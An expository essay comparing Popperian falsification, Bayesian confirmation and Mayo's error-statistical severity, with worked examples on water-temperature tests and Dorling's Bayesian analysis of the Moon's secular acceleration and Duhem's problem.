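# How scientists decide which theories to believe, test and use: Bayesian and error-statistical accounts compared

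## What it means to judge a theory: falsification, probability and severe tests

Philosophers of science use the term "theory choice" for scientists' decisions about which theories to test, fund, publish, believe or act on. Two physicists can agree on every instrument reading and still disagree about whether the theory behind the experiment deserves another year of work. The same readings usually fit more than one theory, and a scientist may reasonably want more evidence before acting on a theory than before testing it again.

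Much of the modern debate about what makes these decisions reasonable is between two accounts. In the Bayesian account, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, a scientist gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. In the error-statistical account, developed chiefly by the American philosopher Deborah Mayo, scientists ask whether a claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed any flaws it had. They generally do not give hypotheses probabilities. Both accounts are easiest to understand after the older account of the Austrian-British philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists learn by refuting theories.

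### Refutation and corroboration

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of a book he wrote in 1934, Popper starts from the logical point that observations can falsify a law of nature but cannot verify it. A law is a universal statement, like "all swans are white". No number of white swans entails it, since the next swan may be black, but a single black swan contradicts it. Falsification means rejecting a hypothesis because an observation contradicts what it predicts. This step is deductive because a theory that entails a false prediction must itself be false. A true prediction does not entail that the theory is true. The asymmetry is reversed for statements that something exists. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "unicorns exist", which one unicorn would establish but no failed search could refute.

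Many philosophers of Popper's day accepted that evidence cannot prove a law but held that it can make the law probable. Popper thought this didn't help, because anyone who infers a probability for the future from past observations needs a principle connecting the two. Experience can support that principle only if one already assumes it, and if the principle is itself merely probable, it needs the same kind of support again. Bayesians usually answer that they start with probabilities and revise them using evidence, rather than deriving them from observations alone. This shifts the question to where the starting probabilities come from.

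In Popper's account of testing, scientists deduce predictions from a new theory and other statements they already accept. They then check by experiment the predictions that the current theory does not yield, especially those it contradicts. If a prediction fails, the new theory is falsified, unless scientists blame an auxiliary hypothesis, a further assumption needed to derive the prediction. Popper admitted that this move is always logically possible and proposed, as a rule of method, that scientists refuse to make it ad hoc. If the prediction comes true, the theory has passed for the time being. Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it had withstood severe tests and no better theory had replaced it.

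Popper distinguished corroboration from probability, though the two are easily confused. Sprenger (2015), in *Two Impossibility Results for Measures of Corroboration*, quotes Popper's later definition of corroboration as "an evaluating report of past performance", which covers how testable the theory is, how severe its tests were and how well it withstood them. The forecast "it will rain or not rain here tomorrow" is certain to come true but gives no information. A bold theory rules out more, so it is less probable and easier to test, and Popper wanted boldness to count in its favour.

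He found it hard to put this into numbers. Write *a* for the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, *b* for the probability of the evidence whether or not it is true, and *p* for the probability of the hypothesis before the test. The degree of corroboration that Popper proposed is then

C = (a − b) / (a + b − a × p).

Popper wanted a bold hypothesis to score higher than a cautious one when both predict the same result, but his formula can do the opposite. If two hypotheses both entail a result whose probability beforehand was 0.5, a bold one with a probability of 0.1 scores about 0.36, while a more cautious one with a probability of 0.4 scores about 0.45. Sprenger proved that no measure that depends only on the three probabilities in this formula can reward both predictive success and boldness while meeting a few modest conditions. One of these is that adding an irrelevant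 claim to a hypothesis should not raise its score. Popper's idea of a severe test may still be sound, but he left no workable way to measure a test's severity.

### What refutation leaves open

A scientist who has rejected every refuted theory still has too many left. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measured points but differ elsewhere. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon (1981), in *Rational Prediction*, made this problem the centre of a long dispute with Popper. His most pressing example is the first man-made nuclear reactor, assembled under the stands of a stadium at the University of Chicago. Physicists had to predict whether the chain reaction would stay under control or spread to the city. One can always write down a theory that fits every earlier measurement but predicts disaster in this reactor. That theory is also unrefuted, so being unrefuted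 cannot be the reason to trust a theory that predicts a controlled reaction instead.

Popper advised acting on the best corroborated theory. But he insisted that corroboration describes only a theory's past performance and predicts nothing about its future performance, because otherwise he would have been readmitting induction, the inference from past cases to future ones. Salmon asked how a report with no bearing on the future could justify a choice about the future. Popper's ally John Watkins replied that a person who has to act has nothing else to go on. Salmon answered that the person could toss a coin or pick the hypothesis with fewer letters in it. Watkins must have meant that there is nothing else *rational* to go on, but whether corroboration is rational for this purpose was the question. Popper's final reply was that he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical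 discussion. Salmon thought this missed the point, since a sceptic can say that all methods of prediction are equally groundless, in which case the lack of a better method is no reason to use this one.

Salmon seems to have the better argument in this exchange. His argument does not justify induction, as he acknowledged, but it does show that Popper relied on some link between past and future success whenever he gave advice about action. Hart and Franks (2026) make the same complaint in *Rethinking the Scientific Method*, where they fault falsificationism for offering no account of how scientists rationally accept theories and act on them, and recommend a Bayesian account.

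Refutation gives even less help in deciding what to test, since it can only come after the experiment. Salmon gives an example in a later essay, *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*. Alessandro Volta's battery gave physicists steady electric currents from 1800, but Hans Christian Oersted discovered that a current moves a compass needle only in 1820. The equipment was cheap and the hypothesis remained unrefuted for those twenty years, yet apparently hardly anyone thought the experiment worth trying. Physicists knew that a static charge doesn't move a needle, and the prevailing picture of nature gave them no reason to expect a current to act differently. The effect can also be missed, because the needle turns to lie across the wire, and an experimenter who starts with it in that position may see nothing. Physicists neglected the experiment because they judged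 the effect implausible, and Popper's logic does not allow for such judgments.

### Shared criteria and different choices

In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn lists five things that scientists want from a theory: accuracy, consistency with itself and with other accepted theories, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. He considered all five standard and widely shared, but argued that two scientists who hold them all can still choose different theories. Each criterion is vague enough that people may differ over how it applies, and the criteria often conflict.

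The choice between Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy and Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy has both problems. Accuracy did not decide it, because Copernicus's system was no more accurate until Kepler rebuilt it more than sixty years after Copernicus's death. Consistency favoured Ptolemy, since the physics of the time, which explained how stones fall and how pumps work, required a stationary earth. Simplicity depended on what one counted. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work in either system, but to explain the broad pattern of the planets' motions, Copernicus needed one circle per planet and Ptolemy needed two. Chemists faced a similar choice over combustion. The oxygen theory accounted for the weights of substances before and after a reaction. The older phlogiston theory, on which burning releases a substance called phlogiston, could explain why metals resemble one another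 more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which of these facts mattered more, and Kuhn saw no rule that either decision would break.

Critics accused Kuhn of making science a matter of "mob psychology". Kuhn thought they had completely misread him, since he was describing good reasons that fall short of proof. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* recounts a later and more serious challenge from the philosopher Samir Okasha, who applied the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to Kuhn's criteria. If each criterion only ranks the theories, without showing *how much* better one is than another, then no method that meets certain reasonable-looking conditions can combine the rankings into one overall ranking. An account that uses numerical degrees can avoid this result, but its proponents must then explain the numbers.

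Salmon proposed such an account. Kuhn had supposed, for the sake of argument, that each scientist chooses by some Bayesian calculation, and had asked whether all rational scientists use the same one. Salmon suggested that they may well use the same calculation but put different numbers into it. The differences Kuhn described would then lie mostly in the prior, the probability that a scientist gives a hypothesis before considering a piece of evidence. Simplicity, fit with accepted theories and analogy with known cases all raise or lower the prior. Salmon treated scope separately, because broad scope makes a theory more informative, and so more desirable, but not more likely to be true. A physicist can therefore reasonably spend a career on a broad theory that she thinks less probable than a narrower rival.

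### Bayes's theorem and where priors come from

The calculation is short. Write H₁ and H₂ for two hypotheses and E for the evidence. Then

P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)].

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds between the hypotheses given the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the prior odds. The second is the Bayes factor, which is the ratio of the two likelihoods. The likelihood of the first hypothesis, P(E|H₁), is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. If a hypothesis doesn't specify a quantity, such as the size of an effect, one averages the likelihood over the possible values, each weighted by its prior probability. Costa (2025) points out in *Evidence and Elimination* that this averaging penalises hypotheses that can be adjusted to fit nearly any result, because they spread their probability thinly over all those results.

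Suppose a scientist gives a hypothesis a prior probability of 0.2. The prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An experiment then yields a Bayes factor of 9, which means that the data were nine times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The posterior odds are 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, and the posterior probability is 2.25/3.25, or about 0.69. A colleague who starts at 0.01 and accepts the same Bayes factor ends at about 0.08, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. After three independent results of the same strength, the first scientist would be at about 0.99 and the second at 0.88, so evidence can reduce a difference in priors, but only if the two agree about the likelihoods.

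In this account, falsification is the limiting case in which a theory makes the observed data impossible, so its likelihood and posterior are both zero. More often the likelihood is only small, and the verdict depends on whether a rival makes the data more probable. Costa concludes that a theory is eliminated when its posterior becomes negligible compared with a competitor's.

To get a probability of 0.69, and not just odds of 2.25 to 1, the scientist in the example needed the probability of the data if the hypothesis is *false*. For a large theory, "false" covers every rival, including those nobody has thought of, a hypothesis that philosophers call the catch-all. Salmon considered its likelihood intractable, because estimating it would require guessing the future history of science. He proposed comparing only named theories, as in the formula above, where the catch-all cancels out. This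 comparison shows which of two theories is more probable, but not whether either is probably true.

Bayesians disagree about what a prior is. To a subjective Bayesian, it is a person's degree of belief. Coherence is the only thing strictly required, meaning that the person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability, so that no set of bets the person considers fair guarantees a loss. Salmon was alarmed that coherence could be the only requirement, because a coherent scientist could give a hypothesis a low prior because of a hangover or a dislike of its author's politics. The philosopher Abner Shimony added constraints based on experience. Hypotheses that serious scientists put forward sometimes succeed, so their priors should not be negligible, but most fail, so their priors should be fairly low and the catch-all should keep a substantial share of the probability.

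Objective Bayesians hold that the available information determines the prior, so two people who know the same things should start from the same prior. They disagree about how to derive it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to derive priors from the logical structure of the language in which scientists state their hypotheses. Salmon took them to be estimates of how often similar hypotheses have succeeded. Many statisticians instead use formal rules, such as a flat prior, which gives equal weight to equal ranges of an unknown quantity. The frequency view works well in a factory. Salmon imagines a new machine that makes 5,000 can openers a day, 1 percent of them defective, and an old one that makes 1,000, 3 percent of them defective. The prior probability that a can opener came from the new machine is 5/6, which is uncontroversial because it follows from the production figures. If the can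 opener is defective, the probability falls to 5/8. A theory of gravity has no such production record, and it is not obvious which past theories to count.

### Severe tests

Mayo takes up the part of Popper's programme that he left unfinished. Her severity requirement, as Mayo, in *Severe Testing* (2025), states it, has two parts. Data warrant a claim only if

1. the claim agrees with the data, and
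2. with high probability, the claim would not have passed the test so well if it were false.

The second part matters most because almost any claim can agree with some data, especially if a researcher chooses the claim after looking at them. Severity is the probability that a test would have given a result that agreed less well with the claim if the claim were false. It describes how thoroughly a method has tested the claim, not the probability that the claim is true.

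In statistics, an error probability is how often a testing procedure would make a given kind of mistake if it were repeated, such as reporting an effect where none exists. The best-known error probability is the p-value, which is the probability, if the tested hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from its prediction as the one observed.

In Mayo's standard example, investigators test the hypothesis that the mean temperature of a body of water is at most 150 degrees Fahrenheit. They take 100 measurements, and individual measurements have a standard deviation of 10 degrees. The standard error of the average, which is its typical chance deviation from the true mean, is 10/√100 = 1 degree. Physicists call one standard error a sigma. The observed average is 152 degrees, two sigma above 150, and the p-value is about 0.02.

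The claim "the mean is above 150" has passed with a severity of about 0.98, because if the true mean were 150 or below, at least 98 percent of such samples would have averaged less than 152. For the stronger claim "above 151", the severity is 0.84. If the true mean were exactly 151, the observed average would be only one sigma higher, and 84 percent of samples would have come out lower. For "above 153", the severity is 0.16. Water with a mean of exactly 153 would usually have produced an average higher than 152, so an average of 152 is a poor reason to think that the mean exceeds 153.

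This guards against the common mistake of treating a statistically significant result as evidence for whatever large effect the investigator had in mind. The same reasoning applies to results that are not significant. If the average had been 151, the investigators could not have rejected the hypothesis of 150 at the two-sigma level. They could still have claimed with severity 0.98 that the mean was below 153, since a mean of 153 would nearly always have produced an average above 151. The claim that the mean was below 151 would have had a severity of only 0.5. A failure to refute a hypothesis is informative to the extent that the test could have detected a departure from it. Severity quantifies this idea, which is close to what Popper meant by corroboration.

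Severity applies most naturally to local claims of this kind, and critics have questioned the step from them to whole theories. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of Mayo's 2018 book argues that one cannot build a well-supported theory out of well-tested parts, because a conjunction is never more probable than any of its members. Mayo answers that when several independent tests support the same conclusion, the overall inference can be more reliable than any one of them. The reviewer replies that she gives no rule for when this gain outweighs the accumulated doubt. The argument from conjunctions is weaker than it seems, since severity is not a probability of truth. But without such a rule, the account is incomplete for anyone who wants to judge a large theory, and Mayo accepts that at any stage only limited aspects of a theory have passed severe tests.

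### The water temperature on both accounts

A Bayesian can analyse the same 100 measurements, given a prior for the mean temperature. With a flat prior, the posterior is a bell curve centred on the observed 152 with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the mean is above 151 is the share of that curve to the right of 151, which is 0.84.

Suppose instead that the investigators have good reason to expect a temperature near 150, and express this as a normal prior centred on 150 with a standard deviation of 1. The prior and the data are equally precise, so the posterior is centred halfway between them, at 151, and its standard deviation shrinks to about 0.71. The probability that the mean is above 151 is now 0.5.

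| Claim about the mean | Severity | Posterior, flat prior | Posterior, prior centred on 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 150 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| above 151 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| above 153 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

The first two columns of numbers are identical, which is not a coincidence for one-sided tests of this kind. Machete (2026), in *Statistical Significance Revisited*, observes more generally that diffuse priors give results that agree with significance tests. But the numbers have different meanings. A severity of 0.84 describes the method, and means that if the true mean were 151, 84 percent of samples would average less than 152. The Bayesian 0.84 is a degree of belief about this body of water. New background knowledge about the water changes the degree of belief, as the last column shows, but not the severity.

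The Bayesian-minded critics van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers regard leaving out this background information as a defect. They objected in 2023 that an average of 152 would give "above 153" a severity of 0.16 even if the water were normally at 100. Mayo replies that an average some fifty sigma above normal would cast doubt on the thermometer, and that being a better guess than 100 does not count in favour of 153. Bayes factors can encourage this mistake when they compare only two values and ignore the rest. On the actual data, the Bayes factor for a mean of exactly 153 against one of exactly 150 is about 4.5 in favour of 153, although "above 153" has barely been tested. A Bayesian who spreads a flat prior over all the temperatures gives "above 153" a probability of 0.16, the same number as its severity. Mayo directs this criticism at Bayes factor tests, not at Bayesian inference as a whole.

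The agreement in the table also depends on how the investigators collected the data. Suppose that instead of fixing the number of measurements at 100, they had kept measuring until the average was two sigma above 150. The likelihoods would be the same, and so would the posteriors. This follows from the likelihood principle, which holds that once the data are in, all their evidence about the hypotheses lies in the likelihoods. Error statisticians reject the principle, and this matters most in medical trials. They consider the evidence weaker when a team can stop whenever it likes, because the team then has much more than a 2 percent chance of reaching two sigma by luck.

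The difference in meaning also matters when someone has to act. Suppose a power plant is warming the water. Closing it for repairs costs $100,000, while leaving it open does $150,000 of damage if the mean temperature is above 151 and none otherwise. If the posterior probability that the mean is above 151 is 0.84, the expected damage is $126,000 and the plant should close. If the posterior is 0.5, the expected damage is $75,000 and the plant should stay open. A severity of 0.84 cannot replace the posterior in this calculation because it is not the probability that the mean is above 151. Mayo treats deciding what to do next as distinct from the inference. An error statistician running the plant would account for the costs when designing the test, by deciding how often to tolerate closing the plant needlessly and how often to tolerate missing a problem.

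## The Moon's acceleration: why a failed prediction did not refute Newton's theory

Popper admitted that scientists can always blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary hypothesis and keep the theory. Nineteenth-century astronomers did this when they found that Newton's theory of gravity accounted for only part of a slow change in the Moon's motion. They gave up an assumption about the Earth's rotation instead, and turned out to be right. The philosopher Jon Dorling used a Bayesian calculation to argue that their reaction was rational. Mayo objected that the calculation describes the astronomers' opinions without showing that those opinions were justified.

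### From triumph to discrepancy

Ancient eclipse records show that the Moon has been getting ahead of where a constant speed would put it. The lead in arcseconds (3,600ths of a degree) is about 10 times the square of the number of centuries. After twenty centuries, the lead is about 4,000 arcseconds, a little over one degree, or about twice the width of the full Moon. Astronomers call this the Moon's secular acceleration because it builds up over centuries instead of going back and forth.

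In 1787 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have derived the whole effect from Newton's theory. The pull of the other planets is slowly making the Earth's orbit more circular. This slightly weakens the Sun's average disturbance of the Moon, so the Moon goes around the Earth a little faster. Laplace's figure agreed with the observations. According to *Adams*, a biographical sketch of the English astronomer John Couch Adams, this counted as a great scientific triumph, and nobody questioned it for about fifty years.

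In 1853 Adams showed, in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion*, that Laplace had left out terms that only seemed negligible. With those terms included, Newton's theory gave an acceleration of only about 6 arcseconds instead of 10. *On the Secular Acceleration of the Moon's Mean Motion* (1862) reached the same result by a new method. The discrepancy of about 4 arcseconds adds up to nearly the width of the Moon over twenty centuries.

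Astronomers had been using the Earth's rotation as their clock. If that rotation is slowing down, the Moon will seem to speed up even if it doesn't. In the 1860s the French astronomer Charles Delaunay and others proposed that the tides slow the rotation. EclipseWise's *Secular Acceleration of the Moon* says the day lengthens by only about 2.3 milliseconds per century, but the error in the clock accumulates to several hours over two thousand years. The tides also push the Moon slowly outward, which makes it orbit more slowly. Its true tidal acceleration is therefore negative (Murray 1957, *The Secular Acceleration of the Moon, and the Lunar Tidal Couple*), and it seems to speed up only because the slowing of the Earth's rotation more than offsets this.

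### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty in the early twentieth century (quoted in Mayo 1997, *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*). A physicist can only test a hypothesis together with others, so when the prediction fails, the physicist learns that at least one hypothesis in the group is wrong, but not which one.

T is Newton's theory, as astronomers applied it to the Moon and planets, and A is the auxiliary hypothesis that nothing changes the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Together they entailed an acceleration of about 6 arcseconds, but astronomers observed 10. From this mismatch we can deduce only that T, A or both are false.

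Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to locate an illness from its effects on the whole body, whereas a watchmaker can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel. Wheeler writes in *Error Statistics and Duhem's Problem* (2000) that Duhem left the choice of what to revise to the "good sense" of physicists. Philosophers who find this unsatisfying want to know when evidence justifies blaming one hypothesis rather than another.

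### Dorling's calculation

Dorling first analysed the episode in 1979. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, simplifies the analysis and tests how much it depends on the numbers. He imagines a typical mid-nineteenth-century astronomer who gives T a probability of 0.9 and A a probability of 0.6, and regards them as independent, so learning about one would not change the probability of the other.

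The astronomer also needs the likelihood of the observed acceleration in each of the four cases. If T and A are both true, the likelihood is zero, because together they predict a different value. If A is false, some poorly understood influence is affecting the Earth's rotation, and this could produce the discrepancy whether or not T is true. Dorling estimated a 1 in 20 chance that such an influence would give the observed value, to within 10 percent and in the right direction.

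In the remaining case, A is true and T is false, so a different theory of gravity must explain the acceleration. Few could, because most of the serious rivals had equations that work the same way forwards and backwards in time, and therefore produce no steady acceleration over centuries. Theories in which gravity takes time to travel can produce one, but Laplace had shown that an appealing class of them makes it far too large unless gravity travels enormously faster than light. Dorling estimated that, of the total probability astronomers gave to rival theories, only 2 percent went to those that predict an effect of roughly the right size, and he thought this generous. Such a rival would still have only a 1 in 20 chance of getting the amount right.

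The factor of 1/20 therefore appears in all three nonzero likelihoods and cancels out. This leaves relative likelihoods of 1, 1 and 0.02.

| Theory T | Auxiliary A | Prior | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
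| false | false | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

The products add up to 0.4012, and dividing each by this total gives the posterior probabilities. Newton's theory is true only in the first two rows, so its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.897. The auxiliary is true only in the first and third rows, so its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

The same figures explain why astronomers were so impressed when Laplace seemed to have predicted the acceleration. If T and A had really entailed the observed value, the agreement would have raised the odds on Newton's theory about thirtyfold, from 9 to 1 to about 270 to 1. The failed prediction lowers them only to about 8.7 to 1. The precision of the prediction greatly strengthens the support from a success, because a chance disturbance would rarely give the right value, but it cancels out of the calculation when the prediction fails.

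The auxiliary loses far more probability than the theory even when it starts out more probable. Dorling checked this by reversing the priors, giving the theory 0.6 and the auxiliary 0.9. The three surviving products are then 0.06, 0.0072 and 0.04, so the theory ends at about 0.56 and the auxiliary at about 0.067. Dorling expected this to surprise most philosophers. It happens because the auxiliary can be true only if some rival theory explains the acceleration, and hardly any rival does.

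### When the blame falls on the theory

Dorling's result takes a simple form in terms of odds. Write *r* for the share of the rivals' probability that belongs to those predicting the observed result. Then

new odds on T = old odds on T / (1 + r × old odds on A).

In the Moon case, r is 0.02 and the odds on the auxiliary are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the failed prediction divides the theory's odds by only 1.03. If every rival predicts the result, r is 1, and the divisor is large when the auxiliary is well supported.

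| Theory before | Auxiliary before | Rivals predicting the result | Theory after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 2% | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 2% | 0.56 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 2% | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 100% | 0.08 | 0.91 |

The third and fourth rows start from the same priors. When few rivals predict the result, the theory's probability barely changes and the auxiliary's drops sharply. When all of them do, the theory's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.09, while the auxiliary's falls only from 0.9 to 0.82. So to decide whether to blame the theory or the auxiliary, a scientist also has to consider how well the theory's rivals predict the result.

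Dorling thought the social sciences usually resemble the fourth row. On his reading, Karl Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, but they rose. A Marxist can say that some extra factor intervened, such as workers' bargaining power. But Marx had to consider such factors very improbable, or he couldn't have predicted a revolution, and nearly every rival theory would have led people to expect rising living standards. The last row shows the result for a convinced believer facing this situation, who starts with a probability of 0.9 for the theory and 0.99 for the auxiliary assumption that no such factor intervened. The believer's probability for the theory should fall to about 0.08, while an astronomer with the same priors in the Moon case should end at 0.75.

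Dorling's other example is Sigmund Freud, who concluded from a patient's dream of white wolves that the patient had once seen his parents having sex in a particular position. The parents denied it. Freud's defenders could say that the parents had repressed the memory, but a denial is what we would expect if Freud's theory is false and the parents are honest. Historians may dispute Dorling's account of Marx or Freud, but his general point requires only that rival theories predict the troublesome result without special assumptions.

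A failed prediction can even count in a theory's favour. Physicists once explained magnetism by tiny electric currents circulating inside matter, and from this they calculated how strongly an iron rod should twist when magnetised. In experiments like those Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas devised, the rod twisted, but the amount differed from the calculation by a factor of two. The calculation was so simple that a mistake was unlikely, and nobody could think of a disturbing influence. Dorling put the odds against such an influence at 1,000 to 1 or more. But without circulating currents, there was hardly any reason to expect a twist of that size. If the probability of such a twist was 1 in 10,000 without the currents, but nearly 1 given the theory and some unknown influence, the odds on the theory would rise about tenfold. Physicists accepted the result as support for the theory, and relativistic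 quantum mechanics later explained the factor of two.

### Whether the numbers justify the verdict

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, calls Dorling's calculation a "homework problem", in which a Bayesian starts with the verdict scientists reached and looks for probabilities that yield it. If we swapped the probabilities Dorling gives the theory and the auxiliary, scientists would blame Newton's theory and keep the auxiliary assumption about the Earth's rotation. Both sets of probabilities are consistent with Bayes's theorem, so someone still has to justify choosing one over the other, which in Mayo's view is Duhem's problem again.

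This objection is correct about the theorem, but the numbers are less arbitrary than it suggests. Dorling supports the 2 percent with physical arguments about which kinds of force can speed up the Moon over centuries. To reverse the verdict, an astronomer would have to name plausible theories of gravity that predict the right acceleration. The calculation at least shows that the dispute should be about whether such theories exist.

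Mayo also objects that a prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves only 0.1 for the catch-all, much less than Shimony had advised. This matters less than it seems in the Moon case, because the auxiliary still gets nearly all the blame when the theory's prior is only 0.5 and the auxiliary's is 0.9 (third row of the table). The 2 percent is harder to defend, because it too is a claim about the catch-all. Dorling allowed for unknown rivals when he chose it, but the physics he cites concerns theories that people had already considered. Hartmann, himself a Bayesian, says in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science* (2024) that placing an unexpected new theory in the old theory's catch-all does not help, since nobody knows anything about the new theory or has given it a probability of its own. Einstein's general relativity was in this position in 1853.

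If half the rivals' probability belonged to theories that predict the acceleration, Dorling's original astronomer would still end with a probability of 0.84 for Newton's theory and 0.07 for the auxiliary. An astronomer who started with 0.5 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary would end with 0.15 and 0.69, and so would mostly blame the theory. The verdict against the auxiliary therefore holds for someone with strong prior reasons to trust the theory and weak ones to trust the auxiliary. Anyone else would need the physical reasons for the 2 percent figure to reach that verdict.

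The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a Bayesian treatment in 2001 that does without this estimate. An astronomer who observes the acceleration learns that the theory and the auxiliary are not both true, and may also learn something else from the particular value. Strevens took Duhem's problem to concern only the first of these, and calculated its effect separately. If T and A are independent, the theory's new probability is

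P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A)).

With the theory at 0.9 and the auxiliary at 0.6, this gives the theory a posterior probability of 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, while the auxiliary falls to 0.13. Swapping the priors swaps the posteriors, so the more probable hypothesis always loses less probability. Dorling's formula gives the same numbers when every rival predicts the result, because both methods then remove the case in which T and A are both true and rescale the other three.

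Strevens meant his formula to give the whole effect only when the observed value has no other bearing on the theory. The Moon's observed acceleration did have another bearing on Newton's theory, since few rivals could explain an acceleration of that size. An astronomer who used the formula alone would ignore this information. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, which compares the two treatments, favors Dorling's.

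### Lack of grounds and evidence of error

Mayo's most important objection concerns the fall in the auxiliary's probability to 0.003. She distinguishes having grounds to believe an auxiliary is false from lacking grounds to believe it is true. If astronomers had only modest evidence that the Earth's rotation was steady, the auxiliary had not passed a severe test. They could not rule out an error there, so they were not justified in blaming Newton's theory. In Mayo's view, this is enough to explain why they kept the theory. But the lack of a severe test does not show that tidal friction or anything else was slowing the Earth. Yet Dorling's astronomer becomes 99.7 percent sure that some such influence is at work, based on the discrepancy and high prior confidence in Newton's theory.

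The two accounts differ here because Dorling averages over theories of gravity. If the auxiliary is true, the observed acceleration would occur only if one of a few improbable rivals to Newton's theory were also true, so observing it is strong evidence against the auxiliary. An error statistician can't take this average because error statisticians don't assign probabilities to the rivals. As long as one unrefuted rival predicts the acceleration, the same acceleration might have been observed even if the auxiliary were true.

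The definition of the auxiliary hypothesis also matters. Dorling defined it broadly, as the claim that no physical influence on the Earth's rotation is large enough to matter, and he listed winds, the building of mountains and changes in the upper atmosphere alongside tidal friction. Mayo states it as a claim about tidal friction alone. A probability of 0.003 for the auxiliary is easier to accept on the broad definition, since it implies only that something is very probably affecting the Earth's rotation enough to matter. But the astronomer then has no reason to single out the tides, and someone still has to find the cause.

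The philosopher Colin Howson defended the Bayesian treatment in *A Logic of Induction* (1997), where he divided the complaint about priors into two parts. In a historical analysis, the priors are meant to represent what the people involved believed, and historians can check them like any other historical claim. As for what people ought to believe, Howson agreed that the Bayesian account doesn't specify priors, but he denied that this is a serious fault. He regarded probability theory as a logic, which people can use to work out what follows from their opinions but not to choose those opinions. Since evidence never determines a single theory, any account will involve some personal judgment, and he thought it should be explicit.

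Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, says that this leaves her charges unanswered. If a Bayesian reports a strong belief that an auxiliary hypothesis is false, Mayo wants to know whether the belief is warranted, and its consistency with the person's other beliefs does not settle that. Howson had in effect conceded that Dorling's calculation cannot settle it. The calculation shows that astronomers with certain beliefs were consistent in keeping Newton's theory, so they need not have been dogmatic, but showing that they were right to suspect the Earth requires evidence about the Earth.

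### Testing the auxiliary separately

Mayo's solution is to get that evidence. She accepts Duhem's comparison with the doctor but draws the opposite conclusion. A doctor can test for strep throat without cutting the patient open, listing every other disease that causes a sore throat, or working out how probable each one is. In the same way, Mayo argues, scientists can test whether a particular factor caused a discrepancy without first deciding how much they trust the main theory. They can create or simulate conditions in which the factor would very probably produce the effect if it could. If the effect does not appear, they can no longer use that factor to save the theory. They can also check whether the factor would produce an effect of the right size and pattern. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) makes a related proposal on behalf of Popper's account, that scientists can measure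 how well the auxiliaries themselves have withstood tests.

Astronomers eventually found evidence of this kind. If the Earth's rotation is slowing, the Sun, Mercury and Venus should seem to speed up as well as the Moon, each in proportion to its usual rate of motion. A flaw in the theory of the Moon's orbit would give no reason to expect this pattern. In 1939 the British astronomer Harold Spencer Jones analysed observations of these bodies and found shared changes, which pointed to the Earth as the common cause. The amount of slowing was harder to explain. In 1957 Murray combined these observations with a theory of tidal friction and found that the ocean tides would have to lose three times as much energy as an earlier calculation for shallow seas had given.

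This was a much better reason to blame the auxiliary hypothesis than the discrepancy alone, but it came more than eighty years after Adams's paper. In the meantime, astronomers had to decide whether to look for a new theory of gravity or study the tides. On Mayo's account, neither explanation had yet passed a severe test, but astronomers could have used Dorling's to judge which was more probable if they trusted the probabilities he put into it.

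Wheeler doubts that separate tests can solve Duhem's problem. On Mayo's account, scientists may blame the theory only after the relevant auxiliaries have passed severe tests. But the list of auxiliaries has no natural end. In the Moon case, it includes the assumptions that tidal friction is negligible, that the instruments are accurate enough and that the seasonal movements of migratory birds do not affect the measured acceleration. Astronomers judge some auxiliaries worth testing and ignore others, such as the one about birds, and Wheeler asks what justifies this division. If they have to test the division too, they need another experiment with its own untested assumptions, and so on.

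He adds that testing factors one at a time can miss combinations. His example is the statistician R. A. Fisher's experiment with a woman who claimed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. With five cups, she has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right by guessing, but only if nothing except the taste of the mixture reveals the order. If the experimenter tests whether tap water reveals it and finds that it doesn't, tap water might still do so when the milk is unpasteurised and the kettle has come to a full boil. To think of testing that combination, the experimenter would need background knowledge that the earlier test did not supply.

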